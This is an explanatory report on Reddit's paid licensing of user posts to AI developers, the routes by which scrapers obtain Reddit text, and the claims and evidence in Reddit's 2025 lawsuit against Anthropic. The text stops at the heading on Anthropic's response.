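# Reddit's data licensing business and its lawsuit against Anthropic

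## Reddit's content, who owns it and how machines reach it

Reddit is a discussion website whose users write, mostly under pseudonyms, about almost anything. Since early 2024 the company has sold AI developers access to users' posts and comments through contracts known as data licences. Its two largest known customers are Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Reddit has also sued companies it accuses of taking the same text without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", and three firms that sell tools for scraping, the bulk copying of web pages by automated programs.

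Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded the San Francisco AI company Anthropic in 2021, according to Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025). Its main product is Claude, a large language model (a program that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it) that people use as a chat assistant.

### Why developers want Reddit's text

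Reddit opened in June 2005 as a place to share links and vote on them. According to *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, it outgrew its rivals because users could easily set up forums, called subreddits, with their own moderators. The moderators are volunteers. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity and the scraping firms, over 100 million people a day now use hundreds of thousands of subreddits, and the site holds billions of posts and comments. Readers vote each one up or down, and upvotes add to the author's public score, or "karma".

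AI developers use this text for training and for retrieval. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Reddit suits training because so much of it is people answering one another, and because the votes serve as free labels of quality. Anthropic's researchers used the votes this way in a 2021 paper, which Reddit's lawyers quote in *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand* (2025). The researchers paired comment threads, labeled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one, and used about 1.1 million such pairs to teach a model which answers people prefer. A model trained this way first needed fewer examples of human preferences in later tuning.

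Retrieval does not change the model. When someone asks which air fryer to buy, the system searches for relevant pages and puts passages from them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links. Perplexity works mainly this way, as Mike Masnick, a critic of Reddit's lawsuits, explains in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). A developer can train a model on a copy of Reddit's posts that is several years old, but retrieval needs a continuing supply of new posts, which Reddit can keep selling.

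### Who owns a post

A person who writes an original Reddit post owns the copyright in it from the moment of writing. Under the 24 September 2024 version of Reddit's terms of use, the User Agreement, which Reddit relies on in court, users keep that ownership and give Reddit a broad licence. It lets Reddit pass posts on to other companies for money without owing the authors royalties. The licence is also non-exclusive, so an author can publish the same words elsewhere, or license them to Anthropic, without asking Reddit.

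Reddit's licence to its users' posts is non-exclusive, which explains a good deal about its lawsuits. Under US law, only someone who owns a copyright or holds an exclusive right under it can sue for infringement, and Reddit does neither. If a company unlawfully copies ten million posts, the infringement claims belong to the users who wrote them. Those users are scattered and mostly anonymous, and they would generally have to register their posts with the US Copyright Office before suing.

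Reddit does own some copyrights. In its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), a brief in the Perplexity case, Reddit claimed copyright in "tens of thousands" of posts, comments and other works that it wrote itself, and in the compilation and arrangement of what users wrote. The works it wrote itself are fewer than one in ten thousand of the billions on the site. A compilation copyright covers the selection and order of the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

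Reddit therefore relies mostly on claims other than copyright infringement. It accuses Anthropic of breach of contract and several torts (civil wrongs), and it told the federal court in California that it was not claiming copyright ownership of "the data itself". Its case against Perplexity and the scraping firms relies chiefly on section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Act lets "any person injured" sue. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York agreed that Reddit need not own the posts to bring such a claim, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

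Reddit emphasizes its copyrights in the New York case and downplays them in the California one. The two positions are compatible, and both help Reddit. Its New York claim depends on Section 1201, which protects only copyrighted works. In California, a copyright claim would have supported Anthropic's argument for moving the case to federal court.

The defendants and their sympathisers stress that users own their posts. Masnick accepts that the Google deal could just about fit within the users' licence, but denies that the licence lets Reddit sue over users' copyrights. Julien Khaleghy, who founded SerpApi, one of the scraping firms, was blunter in a statement in The Salem News: "Reddit doesn't own it. The people who wrote it own it." Khaleghy is right about ownership, but SerpApi is poorly placed to speak for users, since it sells access to search results that contain their words. The New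 York ruling, though only preliminary, also means that ownership does not settle who may sue under section 1201.

### Four routes from a post to a machine

Suppose someone uses a throwaway Reddit account to post about coming off sleeping pills, then deletes the post eight months later, worried that a colleague might recognise the details. What then happens to the text depends on how machines copied it before the deletion.

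Reddit wants programs to get its data through its API, an interface that lets a site share data with other programs on its own terms. According to Reddit, a developer needs prior approval, and the program must identify itself and stay under a limit on requests. A company needs a separate contract to use the data commercially or to train a model. Google has such a contract, which reportedly costs it $60 million a year. The sleeping-pill post is a tiny part of what Google pays for, and its author gets none of the money.

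The author does get some protection. Reddit licenses only public posts, never private messages, and it bars its partners from using posts to identify people or run background checks, as ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* reported. When the author deletes a post, Reddit's Compliance API automatically notifies licensees, who must then delete their copies.

This should work well enough for retrieval, because once a licensee has removed the post, its system can no longer fetch it. Removing the post's influence on training is harder. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, asked whether anyone can really disentangle a deleted post from training data. A licensee can leave the post out of its next model, but a model trained before the deletion has already learned from it, and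 nobody is likely to retrain a large model to remove one 400-word post. When Reddit described the benefit of its licences to the court, it mentioned removing deleted posts from "AI training sets", but not from models already trained on them.

A scraper that goes directly to Reddit skips all this. It requests the page much as a browser would and keeps the text. Reddit tries to stop it by limiting how many requests one user or internet address can make, using software to look for unusual traffic, and showing CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). If the scraper gets through, Reddit receives no payment and has to pay for the traffic, because the networks that deliver its pages charge by volume. Deleting the post keeps later scrapers from collecting it, but scrapers that already have it get no notice, and their copies remain.

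Reddit also has a robots.txt file, which any site can use to tell automated visitors what they may fetch. Reddit's current file asks every crawler the company has not approved to stay away. *RFC 9309*, the specification published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file does not block anything, so a crawler that never checks it can still fetch the page unless some other defence stops it.

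In December 2025, a New York federal judge ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that a crawler that ignores robots.txt does not circumvent an access control under section 1201. As the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) recounts, Judge Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis tried again with more detail, alleging that reputable operators set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own to stop obeying. Stein rejected this argument too, because obedience still depended on a choice by whoever built the crawler.

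Reddit's User Agreement forbids crawling that departs from its robots.txt file, so ignoring the file could still be a breach of contract, but only if the crawler's operator accepted the agreement.

Some developers download Reddit text from third parties that collected it earlier, rather than from Reddit itself. Pushshift, for example, gathered Reddit posts and comments in bulk and published them as archives, which researchers used heavily. Common Crawl, a non-profit, crawls the wider web and gives away its snapshots. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had obtained Ziff Davis articles both from existing collections of scraped pages and with OpenAI's own crawler.

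Such archives are often free, so a developer who uses this route may pay no one. If an archive captured the sleeping-pill post during its eight months online, the post stays there until the archive's keeper removes it, and it stays in every copy of the archive that people have already downloaded. Reddit's contract and trespass claims fit this route badly, because a developer who only downloads an archive has not used Reddit's servers and may never have agreed to its terms.

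The last route to Reddit's content is through Google. When someone searches for "sleeping pills withdrawal", Google may show the post's title and a few sentences of it. Google wants people to see those results but wants to keep programs out, so it runs SearchGuard, which sets tests that an ordinary automated visitor fails. SerpApi sells a service that returns Google's results as data, and Reddit alleges that SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors. According to Reddit, Perplexity uses the service to collect snippets of Reddit posts and adds them to the store of text from which it answers questions. Neither Reddit nor the post's author earns anything from SerpApi's sales, though if Perplexity links to the thread, as Masnick stresses, some readers may follow the link.

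After the deletion, the snippet should drop out of Google's results once Google updates its index, but a copy stored by an answer engine can remain. According to Loeb & Loeb, the New York court found that people discuss subjects like addiction and mental health candidly on Reddit partly because they can delete what they wrote, and that Reddit had adequately alleged that companies that defeat deletion harm its reputation. SearchGuard also fared better than robots.txt had, because the judge held that it counts as an access control and likened it to a door that recognises residents' faces and opens only for them.

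### State and federal courts

In the United States, state courts hear most disputes over contracts and torts, while federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law, including copyright, and some disputes between parties from different states. Reddit and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so only a question of federal law could bring their dispute into federal court. A defendant who thinks a state case belongs in federal court can transfer it there, which is called removal. If the federal judge disagrees, the judge sends it back, which is called remand.

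Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 4 June 2025. Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July, arguing that most of Reddit's claims were copyright claims in substance. On 30 March 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reported. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had done what Reddit alleges. Reddit's suit against Perplexity and the scraping firms has been in federal court from the start because it relies on section 1201, a federal law.

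## From free access to paid licences, 2023 to 2024

Before 2023, Reddit gave developers free access to its API, which it now sells. Some used it to build popular phone apps that competed with Reddit's own. Reddit had net losses of $158.6 million in 2022 and $90.8 million in 2023, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the prospectus for its initial public offering. About 98% of its revenue in both years came from advertising.

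### The 2023 API prices

In April 2023 Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay. He had AI developers in mind, and told the New York Times that he had a problem with "crawling Reddit, generating value and not returning any of that value to our users", as Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. Reddit was also reportedly preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look for a second source of income.

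Reddit set the price at 24 cents per thousand requests, starting on 1 July, with a free allowance for small programs. Phone apps were the first affected. Apollo, a popular app for browsing Reddit, was making about seven billion requests a month, which would cost roughly $20 million a year at the new price. On 8 June its creator, Christian Selig, said he had no choice but to shut it down, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

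By then Huffman was mostly arguing about apps. In an interview excerpted on Slashdot, he said that the API "was never designed to support third-party apps", blamed himself for letting them exist, and said he had not known how much they were profiting. When the interviewer asked whether Apollo and two other apps that planned to close added value to Reddit, he answered, "Not as much as they take." Fortune (2023) reported that he also said heavy users of the API cost too much to support, and that Reddit stressed that most API users would pay nothing. Third-party apps also showed people Reddit's content without its advertisements, which the company listed in its prospectus as a threat to its advertising revenue.

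The new prices hurt the apps far more than they could have hurt AI developers. One API request can return up to a hundred posts or comments. Reddit held a little over 17 billion of them at the end of 2023, so fetching them all would in principle have taken about 170 million requests and cost roughly $41,000, a negligible sum for a large AI developer. The API terms mattered much more to these companies, because they required Reddit's separate permission for commercial use and model training. Developers could also avoid the API charges by scraping the website or downloading an archive. Reddit cut off API access for one such archive, Pushshift, in May 2023 and later restored access only for moderators.

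Many moderators sided with the apps, and on 12 June 2023 they began a protest in which thousands of subreddits "went dark", meaning outsiders could no longer read them. Most planned to reopen after two days, but Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune that some, including the very large r/music and r/videos, would stay closed longer. The moderators' main complaint was practical, because they did their unpaid work on third-party apps, which they found faster and better equipped than Reddit's official one. They warned that spam would get through without good tools.

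Reddit kept its prices despite the protest. According to Quartz, the moderators of r/gaming reopened the forum under pressure from the company, while calling Huffman "the Kmart version of Elon Musk". Musk had announced in March that access to Twitter's API would cost $42,000 a month. In its prospectus, Reddit told investors that the protesters had in many cases broken its site-wide rules and that the protests had not had a material effect on the business, but it warned that another protest might. Volunteers keep Reddit's forums readable, so both Reddit and the companies that license its conversations depend on them.

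### The Google and OpenAI agreements

Reddit signed its first large data licences in January 2024. In a draft prospectus submitted confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 5 February, Reddit said the licences had a total value of $203.0 million and ran for two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of that as revenue in 2024 and the rest afterwards. The version it published later that month had the same total and contract lengths, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*.

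The $66.4 million equals about 8% of Reddit's 2023 revenue. That is modest compared with advertising revenue, but Reddit already had the data and the API, so it presumably spent little to earn the money. Huffman told reporters that the "other revenue" line in Reddit's accounts, which includes data licensing, had risen from almost nothing to $20 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). He said licensing "doesn't make or break Reddit" and did not expect it to become the company's largest business.

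Most of the money apparently came from Google. Shortly before the public filing, Reuters reported that Google would pay about $60 million a year, though neither company has confirmed the figure. It is consistent with the prospectus, in which Reddit disclosed that one unnamed partner accounted for "a substantial portion" of its licensing revenue. Sixty million dollars would be nine-tenths of the minimum Reddit expected from its licences in 2024. Reddit warned investors that its partners might not renew, or might renew for less. Because Reddit had so few partners, losing one could eliminate most of its licensing revenue.

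Google and Reddit announced their agreement on 22 February. Google got live, structured access to Reddit posts, which it could display in its products and use to train models, and Reddit got to use Google's AI tools to improve its search. Google added that the agreement did not change how it used Reddit pages that anyone could crawl, including for training, so it was not conceding that it had needed a licence before. It seems to have been paying for a better and steadier supply, and perhaps to avoid a dispute with Reddit, so the $60 million is weak evidence of what a company owes for scraping public pages.

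OpenAI followed with its own API deal three months later, on 16 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned 8.7% of Reddit. In a Fortune newsletter that February, Robison (2024) had estimated that the stake could be worth $435 million and joked that OpenAI might turn it into an API deal. To address the conflict of interest, the companies said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal.

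The agreement lets OpenAI bring Reddit content into ChatGPT and other products, with the same kind of live access that Google has. In return, Reddit can build features for users and moderators on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became an advertising partner. The companies did not disclose a price. A Similarweb survey of data deals lists the $203 million next to the OpenAI agreement, but that total covers contracts Reddit signed in January, so OpenAI's payments are presumably additional.

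| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 22 February 2024 | 16 May 2024 |
| Price | About $60 million a year (press report, unconfirmed) | Undisclosed |
| Length | Undisclosed, though Reddit's January 2024 contracts run for two to three years | Undisclosed |
| Data (public) | Live, structured posts and comments through the API | Live, structured posts and comments through the API |
| Uses (public) | Display in Google products, training | Reddit content in ChatGPT and other products |
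| What Reddit gets besides money (public) | Use of Google's AI tools | Use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI as an advertising partner |
| Full contract | Secret | Secret |

The smaller customers are harder to trace. Reddit's *Q1 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024) reported new data licensing partnerships. A later licensee, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, signed up to create data and analytics products for the financial industry, according to Reddit's *Q4 24 Shareholder Letter*. Reddit had anticipated such buyers in its prospectus, which mentioned automated trading programs and investors who want to gauge the market's mood. Traders have good reason to watch Reddit, since in 2021 members of the subreddit r/wallstreetbets helped drive up the share price of the retailer GameStop.

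### What a licensee gets and what it accepts

A scraper receives whole web pages, so its operator has to write software to separate the comments from the menus, buttons and advertisements. That software tends to break when Reddit changes its page design. The API delivers each comment as a record with labelled fields for the text, account name, subreddit, time, score and the comment it replies to. A developer can see at once that one answer got 900 upvotes and another got two. The API also supplies data continuously, which retrieval requires.

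In the prospectus, Reddit said it sells access to real-time streams of public discussion, for customers whose requests exceed the free limits. It also licenses data for training models, which can include old posts as well as new ones. Reddit generally records the income evenly over the life of a contract, which suggests that the large licensees pay for a period of access rather than for each post. The licences also require Reddit to meet performance requirements for its API, and it warned investors that it might fail to do so.

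Some of the restrictions on licensees are public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024), licensees may not use deleted posts, pass content to law enforcement agencies, use it to infringe intellectual property rights or send users advertisements without their consent. According to Axios, Huffman said they also may not build a competitor to Reddit or train AI that generates spam.

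The rule on deleted posts depends on the Compliance API, the feed that notifies licensees of deletions. To find deletions without it, a scraper would have to revisit every page repeatedly, which is expensive and creates the kind of traffic Reddit tries to block. So Reddit has a fair point when it argues that licences protect users who later delete their posts.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. The contracts are secret, so they do not know how quickly a licensee must delete a post, whether Reddit may inspect the licensee's systems or what happens if the licensee ignores the feed. Neither Reddit nor its licensees have published an audit. Reddit warned investors that it "may be unable to adequately control the misbehavior of partners". A user who deletes a post has to trust Google and OpenAI to honour contracts that the user cannot read or enforce.

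### Closing the site to everyone else

Reddit wrote in its prospectus that some developers had already built very large commercial models with its data and might decline to license it "given its open nature". It planned to "vigorously enforce" its terms against them, but admitted that this could take years and might fail. It also worried that people would ask chatbots their questions instead of visiting Reddit, and named "ChatGPT, Bard, and Anthropic" as competitors of this kind. Within four months of the prospectus, Reddit was receiving payments from both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, whose chatbot was then called Bard. It sued Anthropic within eighteen months.

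On 9 May 2024 Reddit published a Public Content Policy, its first general statement of who may use public posts and how. In its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit complained of commercial entities that collect public data in bulk "with no regard for user rights or privacy" and ignore users' removal requests. Huffman said Reddit would stay open to readers, but anyone who wanted to crawl it would need an agreement. Businesses would have to negotiate "bespoke" terms, in a process he compared to buying a company.

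Researchers and platforms like the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves web pages, might get free access, though with conditions. In August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Huffman to ask about Reddit's policies on researchers' access. Lofgren (2024) argued that properly understanding how people behave and make decisions today requires knowing how they interact with online platforms. By choosing who gets access, a single company now decides a good part of what social scientists can study.

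At the start of July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to ask all crawlers without an agreement to stay away. Microsoft obeyed, and its search engine Bing stopped collecting new Reddit posts. DuckDuckGo, which takes many of its results from Bing, lost them too. For some time Google was the only major search engine that could show recent Reddit threads. Reddit denied that this was connected to its licence with Google. It said it had been talking to several search engines, and that some could not or would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI.

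That explanation is plausible, because a company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot can use the same crawled pages for both. But robots.txt is only a request, so the change excluded Bing, which complied, without stopping the scrapers that ignored it, and those were the companies Reddit complained about most. The change also gave Google an advantage over rival search engines, whether or not Google had asked for one.

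In May, Huffman declined to identify the companies he considered unethical, although he said he looked forward to doing so and would "happily" name them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At the end of July, he told The Verge that they were Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity. He accused them of acting as though everything on the internet were free to use, and said that blocking them had been a nuisance. Reddit later sued two of the three, including Anthropic, which it took to court almost a year after Huffman named it publicly.

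### Users' consent and the FTC inquiry

Reddit did not ask its users before it sold access to their posts, and it does not share the licence fees with them. Many complained on the site. The Record pointed out in March 2024 that, for most of Reddit's nearly twenty years, few users could have imagined that their discussions would train AI models. It added that many critics saw the plan as a cynical attempt to raise the share price. In April 2023, Huffman had objected to companies that profit from Reddit and return nothing "to our users", but he then signed contracts that pay the company rather than its users.

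Reddit's legal justification is the licence that users grant it in the User Agreement. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the agreement as it stood in September 2024. The agreement covers the website, the apps and the API, and people accept it by using the site. It offers no separate choice about AI, so someone who wants to take part in a forum for new parents but keep their posts out of Google's models has to stop posting or delete what they wrote.

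The user agreement is probably enough as a matter of contract, but it is a weak form of consent, since most people do not read such agreements and those who joined in 2010 could hardly have considered a use that did not yet exist. Reddit can reply that the posts were already public and that scrapers were taking them on worse terms. That is true, and it is a good reason to prefer licensed use to scraping, but it does not show that users would have agreed to either.

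The complaint about money is weaker than it looks, because nearly every user's share would have been trivial. If Reddit had divided the whole $203 million among the posts and comments on the site at the end of 2023, it would have come to about 1.2 cents each. Someone who had written 5,000 comments would have received $60 over two or three years. A few very prolific users would have received more, and moderators would also have had a claim, since their work helps make the data valuable. Whether Reddit should have asked users for permission seems the more serious question.

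When it went public, Reddit set aside shares that eligible users and moderators could buy at the offering price, and it reserved about 1% of its common stock for community programmes. Huffman wrote in the prospectus that he wanted "our users to be our owners". A separate Contributor Program lets some people earn money from their posts. None of this compensated users for the data licences.

Staff at the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to Reddit on 14 March 2024, a week before its shares began trading. They told the company that they were conducting a non-public inquiry into its "sale, licensing, or sharing" of users' content for AI training. Reddit disclosed the letter the next day in its *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2024). Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024) noted that the agency's earlier inquiries into AI deals had appeared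 to focus on investments in AI companies, so this one suggested a wider interest.

The FTC can act against practices that are "unfair or deceptive". A month before the letter, its staff had warned companies that they might break this rule by quietly rewriting their terms to use existing customers' data for AI. Reddit was in a better position than some, because its terms had long allowed it to share posts with partner companies. It replied that it was "not surprised" by the inquiry, given how new such deals were, and that it did not believe it had done anything unfair or deceptive. It also warned investors that the inquiry could lead to fines or force Reddit to change its products.

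No such result has become public. Almost a year later, Reddit still listed the inquiry among its risks, in nearly the same words, and disclosed no findings, charges or settlement. The FTC can end a non-public inquiry without announcing it, so the staff may have found nothing wrong or may just have moved on to other work.

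## June 2025: what Reddit accuses Anthropic of

Reddit sued Anthropic on 4 June 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court (case CGC-25-625892). Much of the 28-page complaint concerns Anthropic's reputation as an unusually careful AI company. According to TheWrap's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Unauthorized Use of Content*, Reddit's lawyers wrote of "the two faces of Anthropic", a public one that professes respect for boundaries and a private one that ignores inconvenient rules. They called the company's stated values "empty marketing gimmicks".

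Reddit summarised its factual allegations in its August *Motion to Remand* (2025). It alleges that Anthropic trained on Reddit posts from 2021, would not take a licence, and kept crawling the site after announcing that it had stopped. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

### The 2021 paper and Claude's own answers

Reddit dates the training to December 2021, citing *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The researchers used Reddit votes to teach a model which answers people prefer. They took comments only from about fifty subreddits that they believed had the best data, including r/AskHistorians, r/changemyview and r/gardening. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests.

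The paper is strong evidence that Anthropic used Reddit's text and thought it valuable, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic scraped Reddit, because the researchers got the text from the Pushshift archive rather than from Reddit.

The paper also does not describe Claude, which Anthropic released to the public in March 2023, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*. Reddit wrote that Anthropic was training "its future AI chatbot, Claude", but the models in the paper were experimental, and those that learned from Reddit votes were learning to score answers. Anthropic may well have reused the data or the method for Claude, but Reddit would need Anthropic's internal records to show it.

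Reddit's lawyers also quoted the paper selectively. They quoted one sentence as saying that training on public data "sourced from e.g. . . . Reddit comments" makes later tuning more efficient. The first ellipsis omits Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, and a second omits Wikipedia. Reddit supplied 1.1 million of about 8.3 million training pairs, or 13%, while Stack Exchange supplied about 70%. The lawyers added that Anthropic had included Reddit data among its "good" samples. In the paper, a "good" sample is only the preferred half of a pair, so every Reddit pair also contains a bad one.

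The other evidence of training is a screenshot in the complaint in which Claude appears to acknowledge that Anthropic trained it on Reddit users' posts, according to TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent*. Reddit treats this as confirmation, but a language model cannot look up a list of the documents in its training data. It generates a likely answer, which could be based on news articles about AI companies training on Reddit. It would be far better evidence if Claude reproduced long passages of obscure Reddit posts word for word.

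Reddit is still probably right that Anthropic trained on text from its site. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Anthropic, like other AI companies, has relied heavily on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The base models in the 2021 paper were trained mostly on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a free snapshot of the web that could have included Reddit pages. It is harder to establish how and when Anthropic got the text, and how much of it went into the models it sells.

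### The licence that Anthropic did not take

Reddit wrote in its complaint that Anthropic "refuses to respect Reddit's guardrails and enter into a license agreement", PYMNTS reported. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic kept scraping after Reddit told it that doing so broke the User Agreement.

Reddit's summary gives no dates, offers or prices for any talks. Anthropic may have rejected a particular contract, let talks stall or never started them. Some caution about the word "refuse" is sensible. In July 2024, The Verge paraphrased Huffman as saying that Microsoft was among the companies "refusing to negotiate", and a Reddit spokesperson then disputed that description, according to Engadget's *Reddit CEO wants Microsoft to pay for its content*.

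The Google and OpenAI deals are central to this part of the case. Reddit argues in its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, that it "has established a market for licensing content". By Reddit's account, Anthropic could have bought access as two of its main competitors did, and its decision not to pay cost Reddit revenue. TechSpot put OpenAI's price at $70 million a year, though neither OpenAI nor Reddit has disclosed it.

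The deals are good evidence that Anthropic had a lawful alternative in 2024 and 2025, but poor evidence about the earlier period. Reddit signed its first large licences in January 2024, two years after the 2021 paper, so Anthropic apparently had no such market to join for more than half of the time covered by the complaint. The deals also cannot show that Anthropic needed a licence, since even Google did not concede that it had needed one.

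Reddit still seemed to want Anthropic as a customer. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company would prefer to settle out of court because the legal process could be slow, according to Claims Journal (2025). The two companies tried mediation on 1 August 2025 but failed to agree.

### The block list and the 100,000 visits

When Huffman complained about Anthropic in July 2024, a company spokesperson replied that "Reddit has been on our block list for web crawling since mid-May". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had not given its crawler any Reddit addresses since then. The block would have begun within days of the release of Reddit's Public Content Policy.

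Reddit calls the statement "demonstrably false" and says its audit logs record more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. It also reads the statement as an admission of earlier wrongdoing. The statement does suggest that Anthropic's crawler had been visiting Reddit before mid-May 2024, but the two companies dispute whether that was wrong.

This is the most specific allegation in the complaint, and it rests on records both sides can check, but some details of the count are still unclear.

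It is unclear how many of the alleged visits by Anthropic's bots succeeded. According to PYMNTS, Reddit alleged in its complaint that the bots "accessed or attempted to access" the site over 100,000 times, but in its later motion it wrote only of access. Bots that Reddit blocked would not have collected any posts. Some of the counted requests could even have been for the robots.txt file, which a crawler has to fetch in order to obey it.

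It is also unclear how Reddit identified the visitors. Crawlers send a name with their requests, and Anthropic's is called ClaudeBot, but anyone can write a scraper that uses that name. PPC Land, drawing on research by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reported that ClaudeBot lacked a verification protocol, which made impostors hard to distinguish from the real crawler. Reddit presumably also has the internet addresses the requests came from, which Anthropic could compare with its own records.

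A log entry records that a program requested a page, but not what happened to the page afterwards. Anthropic might have trained a model on it, used it to answer one person's question or thrown it away. Reddit can find out only by getting Anthropic's files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

For a crawler, 100,000 visits is a small number. Over the roughly ten months before the lawsuit, it averages a little over 300 a day. In July 2024, ClaudeBot hit the website of iFixit, which publishes repair guides, a million times in one day (404 Media, *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit's Website a Million Times in a Day*). If each visit to Reddit had returned a hundred comments, the total would be ten million, less than a tenth of one percent of what Reddit held at the end of 2023. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, and Reddit may have missed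 visits by bots that hid their identity. But if Claude learned a great deal from Reddit, most of the text probably came from earlier crawling or from archives.

Even a few hundred successful visits would be enough to contradict Anthropic's statement, but they would not show that Anthropic lied. It could have been an honest mistake, for instance if an engineer set up the block list badly or a second crawler did not use it.

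The visits would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that it honours robots.txt. Before May 2024 Reddit's file contained the remark "Our robots.txt file is for search engines", which did not make clear whether commercial crawlers were allowed. A blanket ban had replaced it by about 25 June 2024, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), so a crawler that obeyed the file would have fetched no Reddit posts in the months Reddit is complaining about.

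### Deleted posts

Reddit alleges that Anthropic may still hold posts that users have deleted. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Anthropic never connected to Reddit's Compliance API, so it gets no notice when a post is deleted. Reddit cites a response from Claude that it had no "way to know with certainty" whether particular training data came from deleted posts. Reddit's lawyers warned that something a person wrote "during a moment of vulnerability" could stay on Anthropic's servers and in its models permanently.

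The inference is reasonable, because if Anthropic copied many Reddit posts, users have surely deleted some of them since, and Anthropic would have had no easy way of knowing which. But Reddit's summary includes no example of a deleted post that Anthropic still has. The 2021 researchers removed deleted comments from their data, though presumably only those already marked as deleted in the archive.

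Reddit also accuses Anthropic of "bypassing" the Compliance API, an odd word for it, since Reddit provides the feed to companies that have signed a licence. This is therefore mostly another complaint about the missing licence, although a user who wants a post gone is harmed either way.

Reddit's complaint accuses Anthropic of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This accusation is weaker because Reddit also didn't ask users before it sold access to their posts, and relied on its User Agreement instead.

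### The five claims and the remedies

Reddit makes five claims, all under California law. It alleges that:

- Anthropic accepted the User Agreement by using the site, then broke it by scraping posts and exploiting them commercially without permission (breach of contract).
- Anthropic took for free what its competitors pay for, and should give up the gain even if the court finds that there was no contract (unjust enrichment).
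- Anthropic's bots used Reddit's servers without permission and took up capacity that Reddit needed for its human users (trespass to chattels).
- Anthropic knowingly made it harder for Reddit to keep the privacy promises in its agreement with users (tortious interference with contract).
- Anthropic did business by unlawful, unfair and fraudulent means, including by falsely saying that it had stopped scraping (unfair competition).

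The fraud allegation also covers Anthropic's public claim to follow robots.txt, according to a case summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*.

The visits after July 2024 could support the contract and trespass claims even if Anthropic never trained on what it fetched, because Reddit objects to the scraping itself. The 2021 paper offers little support for the trespass claim, since the data came from an archive, but it helps Reddit argue that Anthropic profited from Reddit's content. As part of that argument, Reddit also cites Amazon, which has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and uses Claude in Alexa. According to PPC Land, Reddit alleges that Anthropic shares "significant profits derived from Reddit data" with Amazon.

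Reddit asked for compensation for its losses, restitution of what Anthropic gained and punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, but it did not name a sum. It claimed that Anthropic had "enriched itself to the tune of tens of billions of dollars", as reported in The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025). That cannot mean revenue, since Anthropic was then taking in about $3 billion a year. Reddit presumably meant the company's valuation. A licence at Google's reported price would have cost Anthropic around $85 million between January 2024 and the lawsuit. The value of the case depends largely on which of these figures a court would start from.

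The court orders Reddit is seeking may threaten Anthropic more than the demand for money. Reddit wants an injunction barring Anthropic from using Reddit content commercially, and specific performance, an order to carry out the terms of a contract. PPC Land reported that Reddit is demanding that Anthropic withdraw from commercial use any technology derived from Reddit content, potentially including Claude. Since Anthropic cannot simply remove Reddit's posts from a finished model, it might have to train a replacement without them. Reddit may not expect a judge to go that far, but the demand strengthens its position in negotiating a licence.

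### Anthropic's response

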